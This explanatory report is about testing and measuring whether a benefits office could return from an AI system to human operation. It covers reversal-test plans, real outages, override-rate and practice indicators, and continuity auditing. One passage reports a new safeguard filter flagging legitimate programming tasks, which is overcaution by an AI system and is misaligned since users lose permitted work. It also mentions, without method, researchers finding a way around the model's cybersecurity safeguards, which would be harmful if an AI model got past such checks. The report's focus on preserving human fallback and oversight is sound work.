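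Good exit rights could make the office more dependent on AI. A director who knows she can change provider has less reason to fear a price rise, and she may decide that the 20 extra clerks are an unnecessary expense. She would be right if price rises were the only risk, because they usually leave time to move. A sudden outage or a court ruling may not, and then she would need the clerks.

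## Rehearsing the return to human operation

The benefits office needs a reversal test to find out whether it could answer its urgent claims tomorrow without AI, because exit rights and a list of trained clerks can't show this. A reversal test is a planned exercise in which the office withdraws the AI system and uses the fallback for real or realistic work. Suppose the office has hired the staff its clause requires, so that 60 practised clerks are at work on an ordinary day.

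### Four kinds of test

More realistic tests reveal more, but they can also hurt more people.

| Test | What happens | What it can reveal | Cost | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Ten managers and clerks talk through a sudden loss of the system | Missing authority, passwords and phone numbers | Half a day each, about €1,400 | Nobody directly |
| Parallel run | On a Saturday, 60 clerks decide copies of 3,000 urgent claims, but only the system's decisions count | Speed, accuracy and missing documents | About €24,000 in overtime | Nobody directly, though the clerks lose a day off |
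| Partial withdrawal | For one day, the system stops handling a district with a tenth of the claims | Whether real payments and letters go out | A day's work for six clerks | 300 urgent claimants, and 700 others who wait longer |
| Full withdrawal | For two days, the system handles no claims | Whether the whole office can meet its service floor | About a week of catching up | 6,000 urgent claimants, and 14,000 others who wait longer |

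Staff in a discussion exercise might discover that the only person who knew how to release payments by hand has retired. But they can't learn through discussion alone that the clerks have slowed down, because everyone in the room may believe the clerks can still decide 50 claims a day.

A parallel run would expose the slower pace, but because the clerks' decisions take no effect, nobody would notice if the payment program rejected them. A partial withdrawal would uncover that problem, but six clerks can easily get help from colleagues, and the test won't show whether the old claims software can handle 60 people at once. Only a full withdrawal tests everything together. The office should start with the cheapest test and fix what it finds before trying the next one.

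Even a full withdrawal of the system for two days gives little evidence of how the office would cope in the seventh week. The clause requires the office to hold its service floor for 60 working days, during which people will fall ill, take holidays and get tired. The office could test its endurance separately by having six clerks decide one district's urgent claims for 60 working days while the system handles everything else. If the clerks fall behind, colleagues can step in.

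### What hospitals and software teams do

Hospitals have to treat patients when their computers fail. Staff switch to paper forms and read-only copies of recent records, and afterwards someone has to enter the paper notes into the system. Planned maintenance gives staff some practice, but hospitals often schedule it at night, when the fewest patients need treatment, so coping well then is weak evidence that staff could cope on a busy Monday morning.

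To test its servers, Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen ones during working hours, while engineers are there to respond. This approach became known as chaos engineering. Engineers first decide how to measure normal service, for example by how many videos start each second. They then cause a fault that affects a small share of users, and end the test if the measure falls too far.

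The benefits office can use the same small first step and stopping rule, but its mistakes can do more harm. A claimant whose rent money arrives late may lose her home, whereas a streaming service can switch to another server within seconds and a viewer can restart a film that stops.

### A test plan for the benefits office

A plan for the full withdrawal might read:

1. *Start signal.* An independent reviewer picks a date in the coming quarter and tells only the director. At 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, the director orders the reversal in a message that begins "This is a test". Wednesday is the first full working day.
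2. *What the office withdraws.* The AI system stops deciding claims, and clerks lose every summary, draft and search tool that relies on it. They may not use other chatbots instead. The system stays on standby, out of their sight.
3. *Service floor.* On both Wednesday and Thursday, the clerks must decide 3,000 urgent claims, and at least 95 of a sample of 100 decisions must be correct.
4. *Stopping rules.* The reviewer ends the test if the clerks have decided fewer than 1,200 urgent claims by noon, if six of the first 50 sampled decisions are wrong, or if another emergency needs the staff. The system then takes over the remaining urgent claims that afternoon. The first two cases count as failures.
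5. *Measurements.* The office records how long the first payment takes, how many clerks are at work, how many claims they decide each hour, which claims they put aside, and every time someone needs help from the provider.
6. *Return to normal.* On Friday, the system must pass a check on 200 past claims before the reviewer lets it resume. Staff first enter all decisions made on paper, so that the system doesn't pay anyone twice. It then works through the waiting claims in batches.

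The noon rule protects claimants by stopping the test early when clerks fall too far behind. If 60 clerks had slowed to 35 claims a day each, they would have decided only 1,050 by noon, so the test would stop and the system could decide the rest before evening.

Clearing the 14,000 non-urgent claims over five working days adds 2,800 claims a day. If the system again leaves a tenth to people and refuses a tenth of the rest, the extra work will need about 11 clerks. The office can draw these clerks from the 20 or so who normally do practice claims.

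The check on Friday matters because a service can be available again without working properly. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC points out that an AI system may answer the same question differently each time. He recommends examining its output after a recovery.

### How little a few successes prove

Suppose the office runs this test every quarter and passes four times in a row. If the chance of failure is the same each time and the tests are independent, the highest failure rate that fits n successes, at the usual 95% level, is:

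highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After four successful quarterly tests in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the fallback's failure rate is 53%, because a fallback that fails 53% of the time would still pass four straight tests about once in 20 attempts. Twelve straight successes, which take three years, lower the bound to 22%. The office would need 59, or nearly 15 years of tests, to get it below 5%.

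These figures are upper limits, so the true failure rate may be much lower. But they rest on generous assumptions. If all 12 tests succeeded because one experienced clerk solved every problem, the fallback may fail the first time she is on holiday. Conditions also change. If six of the 60 clerks leave each year, 18 of them will be new by the end of the third year, and the earliest tests will have involved a different team.

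The office can learn more from each test by looking at how close the office came to failing. A pass with 3,010 urgent claims means that one more absent clerk would have caused a failure, while a pass with 3,300 means that the office could still have passed with six more clerks absent. A failure is also useful if it identifies a fault the office can fix, though the repaired fallback then needs new tests.

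### When Italy lost ChatGPT

Unplanned withdrawals of AI systems provide evidence of how people return to human operation when they couldn't prepare for it. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return on 28 April. The regulator gave no warning, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the four after. The ban had no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' work, but they closed fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Less experienced Italian users were about 10%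 more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing these users down, or that it had been distracting them.

A longer study of the same ban reached a different conclusion. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and that novices' productivity had benefited most from using it. They argue that four days are too few to show the effect, because programmers design, write and test software over longer cycles. This is a good reason to trust the longer study more on the overall effect, but it doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree about novices.

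The benefits office can take little reassurance from either study. ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, so programmers had had little time to forget how to work without it. They could also still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in Italian searches for VPN services and in the use of the Tor network, both of which can hide a user's location. The office's plan forbids other chatbots because using them would hide how much clerks depend on AI.

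### What later outages reveal

Outages can show who relies on AI even when users don't say so. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading fell significantly while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies with fresh news. Two articles from SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng works, give different figures for the drop, about 6% and about 10%. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that the volume of trading by individual investors fell by 5.6%.

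The study most relevant to planning a reversal test examines building software separately from running it. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) compiled a register of AI outages that includes 709 disruptions, each lasting between an hour and a day, at 17 companies that develop AI models. Wu compared disruptions in the AI services that programmers use with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people run automated trading programs. Anyone can see on Ethereum when a trader releases a new program and when an existing one trades.

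On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval 49% to 92%), and it was similarly low two days later. Over four days, traders released about 15% fewer programs than expected, so some work was delayed or never done. Programs already in use kept trading normally.

The office could have the same hidden weakness. In its planned retreat, fixed rules decide 2,000 simple claims a day without AI. If staff need an AI coding tool to update those rules, the software will keep running during an outage, but nobody may be able to change it when the benefit rates change. A two-day test would probably miss this, so the office could include an invented change to the benefit rules and check whether staff can update the software without the AI tool.

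Losing an AI assistant doesn't always slow people down. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, perhaps because they had learned from its suggestions. But those agents, like the colonoscopy doctors, had been doing the work themselves all along.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how people behave during a planned withdrawal. The researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea, more than half of them students, to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. The participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. Some accepted lower standards, and others put tasks off until the study ended or abandoned them. They were also reluctant to ask other people for help, although some who did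 found it more useful than AI.

These reactions suggest what the office should look for, though ten volunteers are too few to show how common the reactions are. A clerk can reach 50 claims a day by putting the hard ones aside until the system returns, so the plan includes counting postponed claims and checking accuracy as well as speed.

The office can also collect this evidence during unplanned outages. Ookla, which tracks internet services, counted 51 days of major disruption at four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. The count relies on user complaints, so it is a rough guide. If the office's own system fails for an afternoon, the office should take the same measurements as in a planned test, since staff won't have cancelled leave to prepare for the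 outage.

### Losing one model for 19 days

Most outages end within hours, but US export controls on two of Anthropic's models caused a much longer one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government ordered it to block foreign nationals from both, after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

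If the benefits office had depended on Fable 5 alone, it would have lost its system for 12 full working days. With 60 clerks, it would have answered every urgent claim but left 84,000 non-urgent claims waiting. With 40 clerks, it would also have left 12,000 urgent claims unanswered. This is still a mild test of dependence, because customers had used the model for only three days and few could have built much around it.

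Fable 5 also came back with a new filter from Anthropic that sends some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that the filter may flag more legitimate programming tasks than before. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a testing group called BridgeMind said the model's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, and that nobody has independently verified this. An office that simply reconnected the old system on 1 July could have restarted with a system that behaved differently without knowing it.

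### When several providers fail together

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. ChannelNews' *AI Outage* reports that Grok failed first, at about 9:30 a.m. New York time, and ChatGPT followed at about 11. ITPro reports that the disruptions lasted around two to three hours. The office's clause wouldn't have required a reversal, since its trigger is four working hours.

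The causes may have been unrelated. OpenAI blamed a routing error and xAI blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem, but none of the companies published a detailed explanation, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the companies shared an unidentified dependency.

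Shared dependencies are plausible in general. Among the disruptions in Wu's register with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud service that the AI company relied on. But 95% of the status reports gave no cause, so the true share could be very different. A second provider could also become overloaded if all of the first one's customers switched to it, although there is no evidence that this happened in September.

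Even a small overlap in what causes two providers to fail makes the second much less reliable as a backup. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a fault that hits both, both will be down at least 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year.

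IBTimes Australia reports that the programming tool Cursor also had problems on 3 September, despite having several providers, and blamed the failures of Grok and Claude. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) warns that a second provider adds complexity and that a customer has to keep testing its own system with each model. Thoughtworks suggests using another host of the same model, which would avoid some of this work. But that wouldn't have helped with Fable 5, because customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost access to it too.

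The benefits office should still have a second provider in case the first goes bankrupt or triples its price. But at least one full test a year should run without either provider. Before that test, the office can ask each provider which cloud services it uses and check whether clerks log in through any of them. If a single failure would stop the AI systems and also lock clerks out of the claims database, the office has no fallback for that failure.

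### Tests that make the fallback look better than it is

If managers know the date of a test, they can cancel leave, clear urgent claims the day before and borrow experienced people from other teams. An office with only 60 clerks could pass this way, with all 60 at work. On an ordinary day, with a tenth of them away, it would decide only 2,700 urgent claims, too few to pass.

People can also choose when to be tested. One participant in Oh and colleagues' study said she wouldn't have taken part if a programming assignment had been due that week. Managers who set the date of a test can similarly avoid the busiest weeks.

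The office should still announce the first full withdrawal to everyone, because it needs to find the most dangerous faults while extra help is available. Later tests should come without notice and use whoever is at work that day. The reviewer should draw the dates at random, so that some tests fall in busy weeks, and publish how many clerks took part.

The more useful an AI system becomes, the harder it is to get permission for any full test. The director may reasonably argue that 3,000 urgent claimants a day are too many to put at risk, and sometimes she will be right. If the office has only 40 clerks, it can already calculate that the fallback would fail, so it would knowingly leave people without rent money if it withdrew the system completely. The office should then run smaller tests while it hires more staff.

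If the office is too afraid to stop using the system for two days, with it on standby and a reviewer ready to stop the test, it has good reason to doubt that it could get through an outage without those safeguards. The director can postpone a test for a real emergency, but she should have to give the reviewer a reason and accept a new date within a month. If she postpones it twice, the office should record the test as failed.

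The first full test is least disruptive if it happens before the clerks leave. When the office still had all 200, it could have switched the system off for a week and still answered every claim. It could also have had 60 of them do the urgent work alone, with the other 140 standing by, to find out whether 60 were enough before dismissing anyone.

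## Measuring how reversible a deployment remains

An office that runs a two-day reversal test every quarter sees how its fallback performs on only eight days a year. Between tests, clerks leave, software changes and skills fade, so the office also needs indicators it can check every month. It should keep these separate from the test results, because they only suggest how the next reversal would go and don't record what happened in an actual one.

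### Results of a reversal

| Result | Unit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to restore the service floor | Working hours from the order until the office decides urgent claims at the required rate | The office may reach the floor for a day and then drop below it |
| Share of service kept | Percentage of a normal day's decisions | 30% could mean all of the urgent claims or none of them |
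| Error rate | Percentage of sampled decisions that are wrong | Clerks may postpone the hard claims, and five errors in a sample of 100 fit a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11% |
| Extra cost | Euros spent above a normal period | It leaves out what claimants lose by waiting |
| Backlog | Claims waiting, and working days needed to clear them | It can shrink because claimants give up |

The office also has to count reversals that never succeed. *MARE* (2022), a framework for supply-chain disruptions, treats a delayed recovery as unsuccessful if no production capacity comes free within five days. If the office reached its floor within a day in three tests and never reached it in a fourth, an average of one day would hide the failure, so the office should report three successes out of four.

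Engineers sometimes combine the depth and length of a disruption into one number, the area under a graph of performance over time, as *Modeling social resilience* (2023) describes. This number can hide differences between disruptions. If an office normally decides 3,000 urgent claims a day, falling 300 short each day for ten days reduces the area by the same amount as deciding none for one day. But the first problem requires a few more clerks, while the second probably means that the claims software failed. *Quantifying Community Resilience Based on Fluctuations in Visits to Point-of-Interest* (2020), which tracks how visits to different kinds of place recover after a disruption, also produces a single score, combining measures such as the lowest level, the days to recovery and the average loss. The benefits office should report such measures separately.

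Results also depend on the disruption. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) points out that resilience can be measured this way only after a disruption, and that a severe one will make any system look worse. An office that recovers in one day during a quiet week may be no better prepared than one that takes three days just after the benefit rules change. Each result should therefore include how many urgent claims arrived, how many clerks were at work and how much warning they had.

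### Indicators between tests

| Indicator | Unit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in practice | Clerks who have decided at least 100 urgent claims without AI in the last 90 days | They may have decided them badly |
| Manual cases per person | Claims decided without AI, per clerk per month | An average of 100 could mean that half the clerks did 200 and the rest did none |
| Share of decisions started by AI | Percentage of claims on which the system makes the first proposal | It is 90% whether the office employs 40 clerks or 200 |
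| Override rate | Percentage of the system's reviewed decisions that clerks change | A low rate may mean a good system or an inattentive reviewer |
| Age of the last export | Days since another system last loaded the office's data successfully | A recent export may still lack the notes on open claims |
| Dependent systems | Programs that would fail or change if the office withdrew the AI system | The payment program counts the same as a minor report, and nobody counts a link that nobody knows about |

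The threshold of 100 claims is invented, but regulators already set minimums for recent practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites US rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence. An airline pilot needs three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. A headcount would not show whether staff have had recent practice. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that organisations often expect their old abilities to return once they remove an AI system, even though the skilled staff and their unwritten knowledge may have gone.

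It is harder to say how much practice is enough. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, derives the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant:

minimum share = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here γ is how fast skill fades, φ is how fast people learn from the AI system's failures, and π is how often the system fails. The share rises as the system improves, because people have fewer failures to learn from. With Bauer's illustrative figures, the share is 75% for software development, where the system fails 30% of the time, and 92% for radiology, where it fails 10% of the time.

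A benefits office that followed this rule would have to give most of its claims back to people. But the formula assumes that people learn only when the AI fails, and clerks also get practice when they decide ordinary claims and hear whether they were right. The office would do better to set its threshold by testing clerks who have done different amounts of manual work.

### What a low override rate means

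The override rate can be the same whether the clerks catch every error or miss most of them. Suppose they check 900 refusals a day and correctly overturn nine, or 1%. If only 1% of the refusals are wrong, the clerks are catching every error. If 5% are wrong, they are catching nine errors out of 45, and 36 claimants a day lose money they should have received.

The office can tell the two apart by planting known errors among the refusals. If the clerks catch only a fifth of the planted errors, an override rate of 1% suggests that about 5% of the system's refusals are wrong, assuming the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this kind of test. It also recommends comparing the override rate with a measured error rate, which can show that a reviewer who never overrides the system isn't really reviewing its decisions.

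Rules can also keep the override rate low. Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a German institute for internet research, the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. An evaluator can learn little about the algorithm or the clerks from a low override rate under such rules.

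A high rate isn't necessarily good either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes, and it should be read together with the time spent on reviews and a close look at individual cases. A clerk who rejects everything will catch every error. Gan and Gan therefore suggest a standard measure of how well someone tells good cases from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases wrongly rejected)

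The function z converts a percentage into a distance on the bell curve. A clerk who catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct decisions scores about 2.5. One who catches 95% but wrongly rejects half of the correct decisions scores about 1.6, so she is worse at the task even though she catches more errors.

Observing how hard reviewers work cannot replace such a test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

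### Candidate indicators from a theory of irreversibility

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) predicts that when organisations make AI easier to deploy without strengthening the limits on its authority, AI systems will start a growing share of decisions, people will intervene less, and approvals will become a formality. It also predicts that work and the handling of exceptions will concentrate in a few AI systems. The benefits office could track these changes by measuring the share of decisions started by AI, the override rate, the share of approvals that take less than 20 seconds, and the share of unusual claims that go to the AI system first.

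Shu and Wei also expect the risk of irreversible harm to rise with the number of actions, even if each action is very safe. If each action independently has probability p of causing such harm, the chance of at least one case in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose one decision in a million does irreversible harm. An office that automates 225,000 decisions a year has a 20% chance of at least one case that year, and an office that automates 2.25 million, as this one does, has an 89% chance. So the office should report how many hard-to-reverse actions its system takes, as well as the error rate.

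These predictions are untested. Shu and Wei describe their work as theoretical and call for case studies and simulations to calibrate it. Some of the signs would also appear in a well-prepared office, since AI can start 90% of decisions while 60 clerks stay in practice. A change in one of these signs is a reason to test the fallback, but doesn't show that it has weakened.

### The Santander scores

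The protocol from Santander's AI lab, which sets gates for automating a role, also contains three measures of reversibility. It requires automated roles to be re-evaluated every quarter, so an organisation might be tempted to use these measures to track its fallback.

The resilience score, in which higher is worse, is a weighted sum of three parts:

resilience score = 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation

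Recovery depends on whether a manual backup exists and how much downtime the organisation can tolerate. The adversarial part depends on whether the role detects new kinds of threat and how many cases go to a person, and correlation depends on how many automated systems rely on the role. Suppose the benefits office can tolerate 24 hours of downtime, its clerks notice new kinds of fraud, a tenth of claims go to people, and two other systems depend on the work. If it reports that a manual backup exists, it scores:

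0.35 × 0.36 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.26

For the backup, the score reflects only whether one exists, so it would have been 0.26 when the office had 200 clerks and is still 0.26 with 40. Even if the office admitted it had no working backup, the score would rise only to 0.36, far below the 0.70 at which a role fails.

The reversal score is the estimated cost of restoring human oversight, divided by €500,000 and capped at 1. A cost of €200,000 scores 0.4. Hiring 20 clerks for a year at a cost of €1.2 million and hiring 160 for €9.6 million both score 1. The cap may matter little when a firm is assessing a single role, but it makes the score useless for showing that a large office's deployment is becoming more expensive to reverse. The office should record the estimate in euros, along with how long the hiring would take.

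The third measure, automation density, covers a whole process:

density = minutes spent on fully automated steps / minutes spent on all steps

The density calculation should use the minutes a person would need for each step. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to process a claim, and AI now does everything except a one-minute sign-off. The density is 9/10, or 0.90. If the office instead used the six seconds the automated steps take, the density would be 0.09, and it would fall further whenever the software got faster.

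Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose a warning when density reaches 0.80. They cancel it if regulation requires a person to take part in at least one step, because they consider that step a defensible point to recover from. Their example is a loan process with five steps of equal length, four of them automated. The table's last row applies their rule to a firm that keeps its human underwriters by choice.

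| Who does the underwriting | Density | Does the warning appear? |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1.00 | Yes |
| AI, with supervision that regulation requires | 0.80 | No |
| A person, by the firm's own choice | 0.80 | Yes |

Under the rule, the firm whose staff still do the underwriting gets a warning, while the one whose staff only supervise it gets reassurance. A legal requirement does have some value, because it stops a firm from quietly abolishing the job to save money. But supervising one of the five steps doesn't keep staff in practice at any of them, including the one they supervise.

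The exemption could also apply very widely, because the protocol's form gives Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as an example of a qualifying regulation, and Article 14 will cover all high-risk systems. The warning could therefore disappear in many of the cases where it matters most. It would be better to drop the exemption and report density next to the share of steps that staff have recently done without AI. Density alone shows how much an organisation has automated, so it is the same whether this office has 40 clerks or 200.

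### Why an average can hide a failure

Suppose the office scores 0.9 on data export, because 90% of its records loaded into a second provider's system, and 0.9 on rollback, because nine of its last ten rehearsals worked. Its 40 clerks are out of practice and can decide only 1,400 urgent claims a day against a floor of 3,000, so it scores 0.47 on staff capacity. The mean is:

(0.90 + 0.90 + 0.47) / 3 = 0.76

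Despite this respectable-looking mean, 1,600 urgent claims a day would go unanswered if the office lost its AI system today. Raising the export and rollback scores to a perfect 1.0 would bring the mean to 0.82 without helping any of those claimants. Giving staff capacity more weight would lower the mean, but the good scores would still offset part of the staff shortage. Santander's resilience score is also an average, which is why losing the backup raised it by only 0.10.

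The minimum is 0.47, which correctly shows that something essential is missing. The minimum is a better summary than the mean when an organisation needs every part at once. But it would stay at 0.47 if the export score dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, so the office could miss a new problem. Using it also means comparing numbers that measure different things, since nine rollbacks out of ten isn't equivalent to 90% of records.

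A profile keeps the original units and sets each result against what the office would need in a particular situation:

| Why the office withdraws the system | Latest result | What it needs | Can it manage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update | 9 of 10 rollbacks worked | A rollback that works, or clerks to cover if it fails | Probably, but it has no cover |
| A tripled price | 90% of records loaded | All open claims | Not until it fixes the export |
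| A court order or a long outage | 1,400 urgent claims a day | 3,000 | No |

The profile also shows that 0.9 may not be good enough. If the 10% of records that failed to load include the open claims, the office can't move to another provider without disrupting payments. A one-line summary for a board could give the number of situations the office could manage and identify the worst one. Shelby hopes to develop a score based on the time and effort needed to replace an AI component. That score would be easier to interpret if it were reported in units of time and effort.

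### Seeing a slow decline

Suppose the office has since hired and trained more clerks, and each quarter it measures how many urgent claims they can decide without AI.

| Quarter | Clerks at work | Claims each decides per day | Urgent claims per day without AI | Claims decided on time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 50 | 3,300 | 96% |
| 2 | 66 | 49 | 3,234 | 97% |
| 3 | 65 | 49 | 3,185 | 97% |
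| 4 | 65 | 48 | 3,120 | 98% |
| 5 | 64 | 48 | 3,072 | 98% |
| 6 | 64 | 47 | 3,008 | 99% |
| 7 | 63 | 47 | 2,961 | 99% |

A pass/fail check of whether the office meets its floor would give six passes in a row and then a failure. If a new clerk takes a year to recruit and train, it would be too late to hire by then.

Gan and Gan give a formula for how much capacity an organisation needs in reserve while it waits for new training to take effect. The office can use it to set a warning line:

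warning line = floor / q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of capacity the office keeps each quarter, and L is the number of quarters before new clerks can help. The office keeps about 98% of its capacity each quarter and needs four quarters to add more, so its warning line is 3,000 / 0.98³, or about 3,190. Its capacity drops below that line in quarter 3. If the office starts hiring then, the new clerks will be ready in quarter 7, just when it needs them. If it lost 10% a quarter, the line would be about 4,120.

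A real series would be less smooth. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 correct cases can distinguish a strong team from a weak one, but in their example it is too imprecise to detect the decline over a single period. The office should therefore use more cases, combine the results of several clerks, and look at the trend over a year or more. It should also keep the mix of claims similar, since an easier set would make the clerks seem to improve.

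The steady improvement in the table's last column is plausible. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) argues that fallback capacity is eroding if output with AI rises while people's unaided performance weakens. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that chose how much human practice to pay for. With the least informative automated checker, the organisation caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when the checker first failed. With the most informative checker, the catch rate fell from 99.3% to 21.5%, because the organisation no longer found practice worth paying for. These figures come from a model with assumed costs, so they illustrate how the problem could arise, not how common it is.

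Managers may even prefer this pattern. *Resilience* (2026) describes organisations in which managers cut safety margins and fallback structures to improve their performance figures, which raised performance but reduced resilience. In interviews, the managers called this rational because their pay depended on performance. A director whose bonus depends on the last column has a reason to let the column beside it fall, so the office should report both columns to the same people.

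### Whether any of these measures has been validated

A measure of reversibility is valid if it predicts how well organisations perform in later reversals. To test one, researchers could record each office's indicators, withdraw its AI system some weeks later, and compare its predicted performance with its actual performance. The measure is worth collecting only if it predicts better than a simple count of staff.

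Researchers would need about 29 offices to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly strong relationship (a correlation of 0.5), and about 85 offices for a correlation of 0.3. One office testing itself every quarter would take more than seven years to collect 29 results, and the results wouldn't be independent.

If an office hires more clerks whenever an indicator falls, it may never suffer the failure that the indicator predicted, and a useful warning will look like a false alarm. Researchers would have to record what each office did in response, or run the test before the office had time to act.

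Nobody appears to have validated any of the measures in this way. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues still have no results from their validation study, and the software that implements their protocol doesn't yet project future scores. Gan and Gan say their proposed assessment isn't a validated checklist. They suggest a trial in which teams receive an automated checker in random order and take regular tests without it. That would show whether the checker weakens people's skills, and a second randomised trial could show whether training prevents this. Neither trial would show whether a whole office could go back to doing the work itself.

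Recent practice is the measure with the best support so far. Gan and Gan cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted how well they flew a manual approach more strongly than total flight experience did. It is therefore sensible to track how many cases each person handles manually. But the study covered only individual pilots performing one manoeuvre, and an office with skilled clerks still can't return to manual work if they can't log in to the systems they need.

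The office can at least check its own indicators. Before each full test, the reviewer could use them to predict how many urgent claims the clerks will decide, and record the number. If the prediction is 3,100 and the clerks decide only 2,600, the indicators leave out something, such as a slow database or a shortage of accounts, which the office can add to the list before the next test.

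## Auditing reversibility through business continuity standards

The benefits office gathers most of its indicators itself, and its director has reasons to want them to look good. The ministry that funds the office may want an outsider to check them. Many organisations already pay auditors to examine their plans for fires, floods and computer failures, often against ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity. The same auditors could examine how the office would manage without its AI system, but the office would have to add several things the standard leaves out.

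### The continuity cycle at the benefits office

ISO (2019) defines business continuity as the capability to keep delivering products and services during a disruption, within acceptable time frames and at a predefined capacity. An organisation first decides which services to cover, then carries out a business impact analysis to work out how the harm from a disruption grows over time.

The certification body ISOQAR's *Guide to the requirements of BS EN ISO 22301:2019* (2025) explains the two main results of this analysis. The "maximum tolerable period of disruption" is how long it would take for the harm to become unacceptable. The "minimum business continuity objective" is the lowest level of service the organisation can accept, which for the benefits office is its service floor of 3,000 urgent claims a day. Organisations usually also set a recovery time objective, a deadline for restoring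 that minimum before the tolerable period runs out.

Suppose the office decides that nobody with an urgent claim should wait more than two working days. The AI system fails at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and at 1 p.m. the office's clause requires a reversal. The 60 clerks decide 1,500 urgent claims that afternoon and leave 1,500 for Tuesday. From then on they can only keep up with new claims, so everyone waits about half a day longer than usual, which is within the limit. But if only 54 clerks are at work, the queue grows by 300 a day. After 13 working days a new urgent claim will wait two days, and if the shortage continues, waits will exceed the limit.

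Many organisations also set a recovery point objective, the amount of recent data they can tolerate losing. If the clerks' own database copies the system's notes only at night, a failure at 5 p.m. could mean losing a day's notes on 10,000 claims.

The office then writes plans, rehearses them, audits itself and corrects what it finds. At each step, it has to add something for AI:

| Step | What a continuity plan usually covers | What the office should add |
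|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services, sites and suppliers | Every AI component behind the claims service, including those in purchased software |
| Impact analysis | Harm from lost service | Harm from wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Recovery objectives | A deadline and a minimum level of service | A limit on wrong decisions |
| Plans | Who responds and how they restore the service | How to work without AI for 60 working days, and how to stop using it for good |
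| Exercises | Scenarios such as a power cut | Withdrawal of the system, and a faulty update that nobody announces |
| Internal audit and review | Whether staff follow the plan | Whether clerks are in practice, and what has changed in the model |

ISOQAR says managers should also review the plan after a real disruption, even if they didn't use it. When three AI providers failed together in September 2026, the outage was too short to trigger the office's clause, but the office would still have to ask whether waiting was the right decision.

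### A limit on wrong answers

A recovery deadline normally runs from the moment a service stops. Shelby describes a lender that starts serving a new group of customers. Its credit model scores every application on time, but the scores become less and less accurate for the new group. The lender never breaches a downtime limit because the service never stops. Shelby recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as failed.

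Suppose the benefits office will accept at most 300 wrongly refused claimants before it stops a fault. The system refuses about 900 claims a day. If 5% of these refusals are wrong and the clerks miss the errors, the office will pass its limit on the seventh working day, so a weekly check gives it one chance to catch the fault in time. If 20% are wrong, it will pass the limit on the second day.

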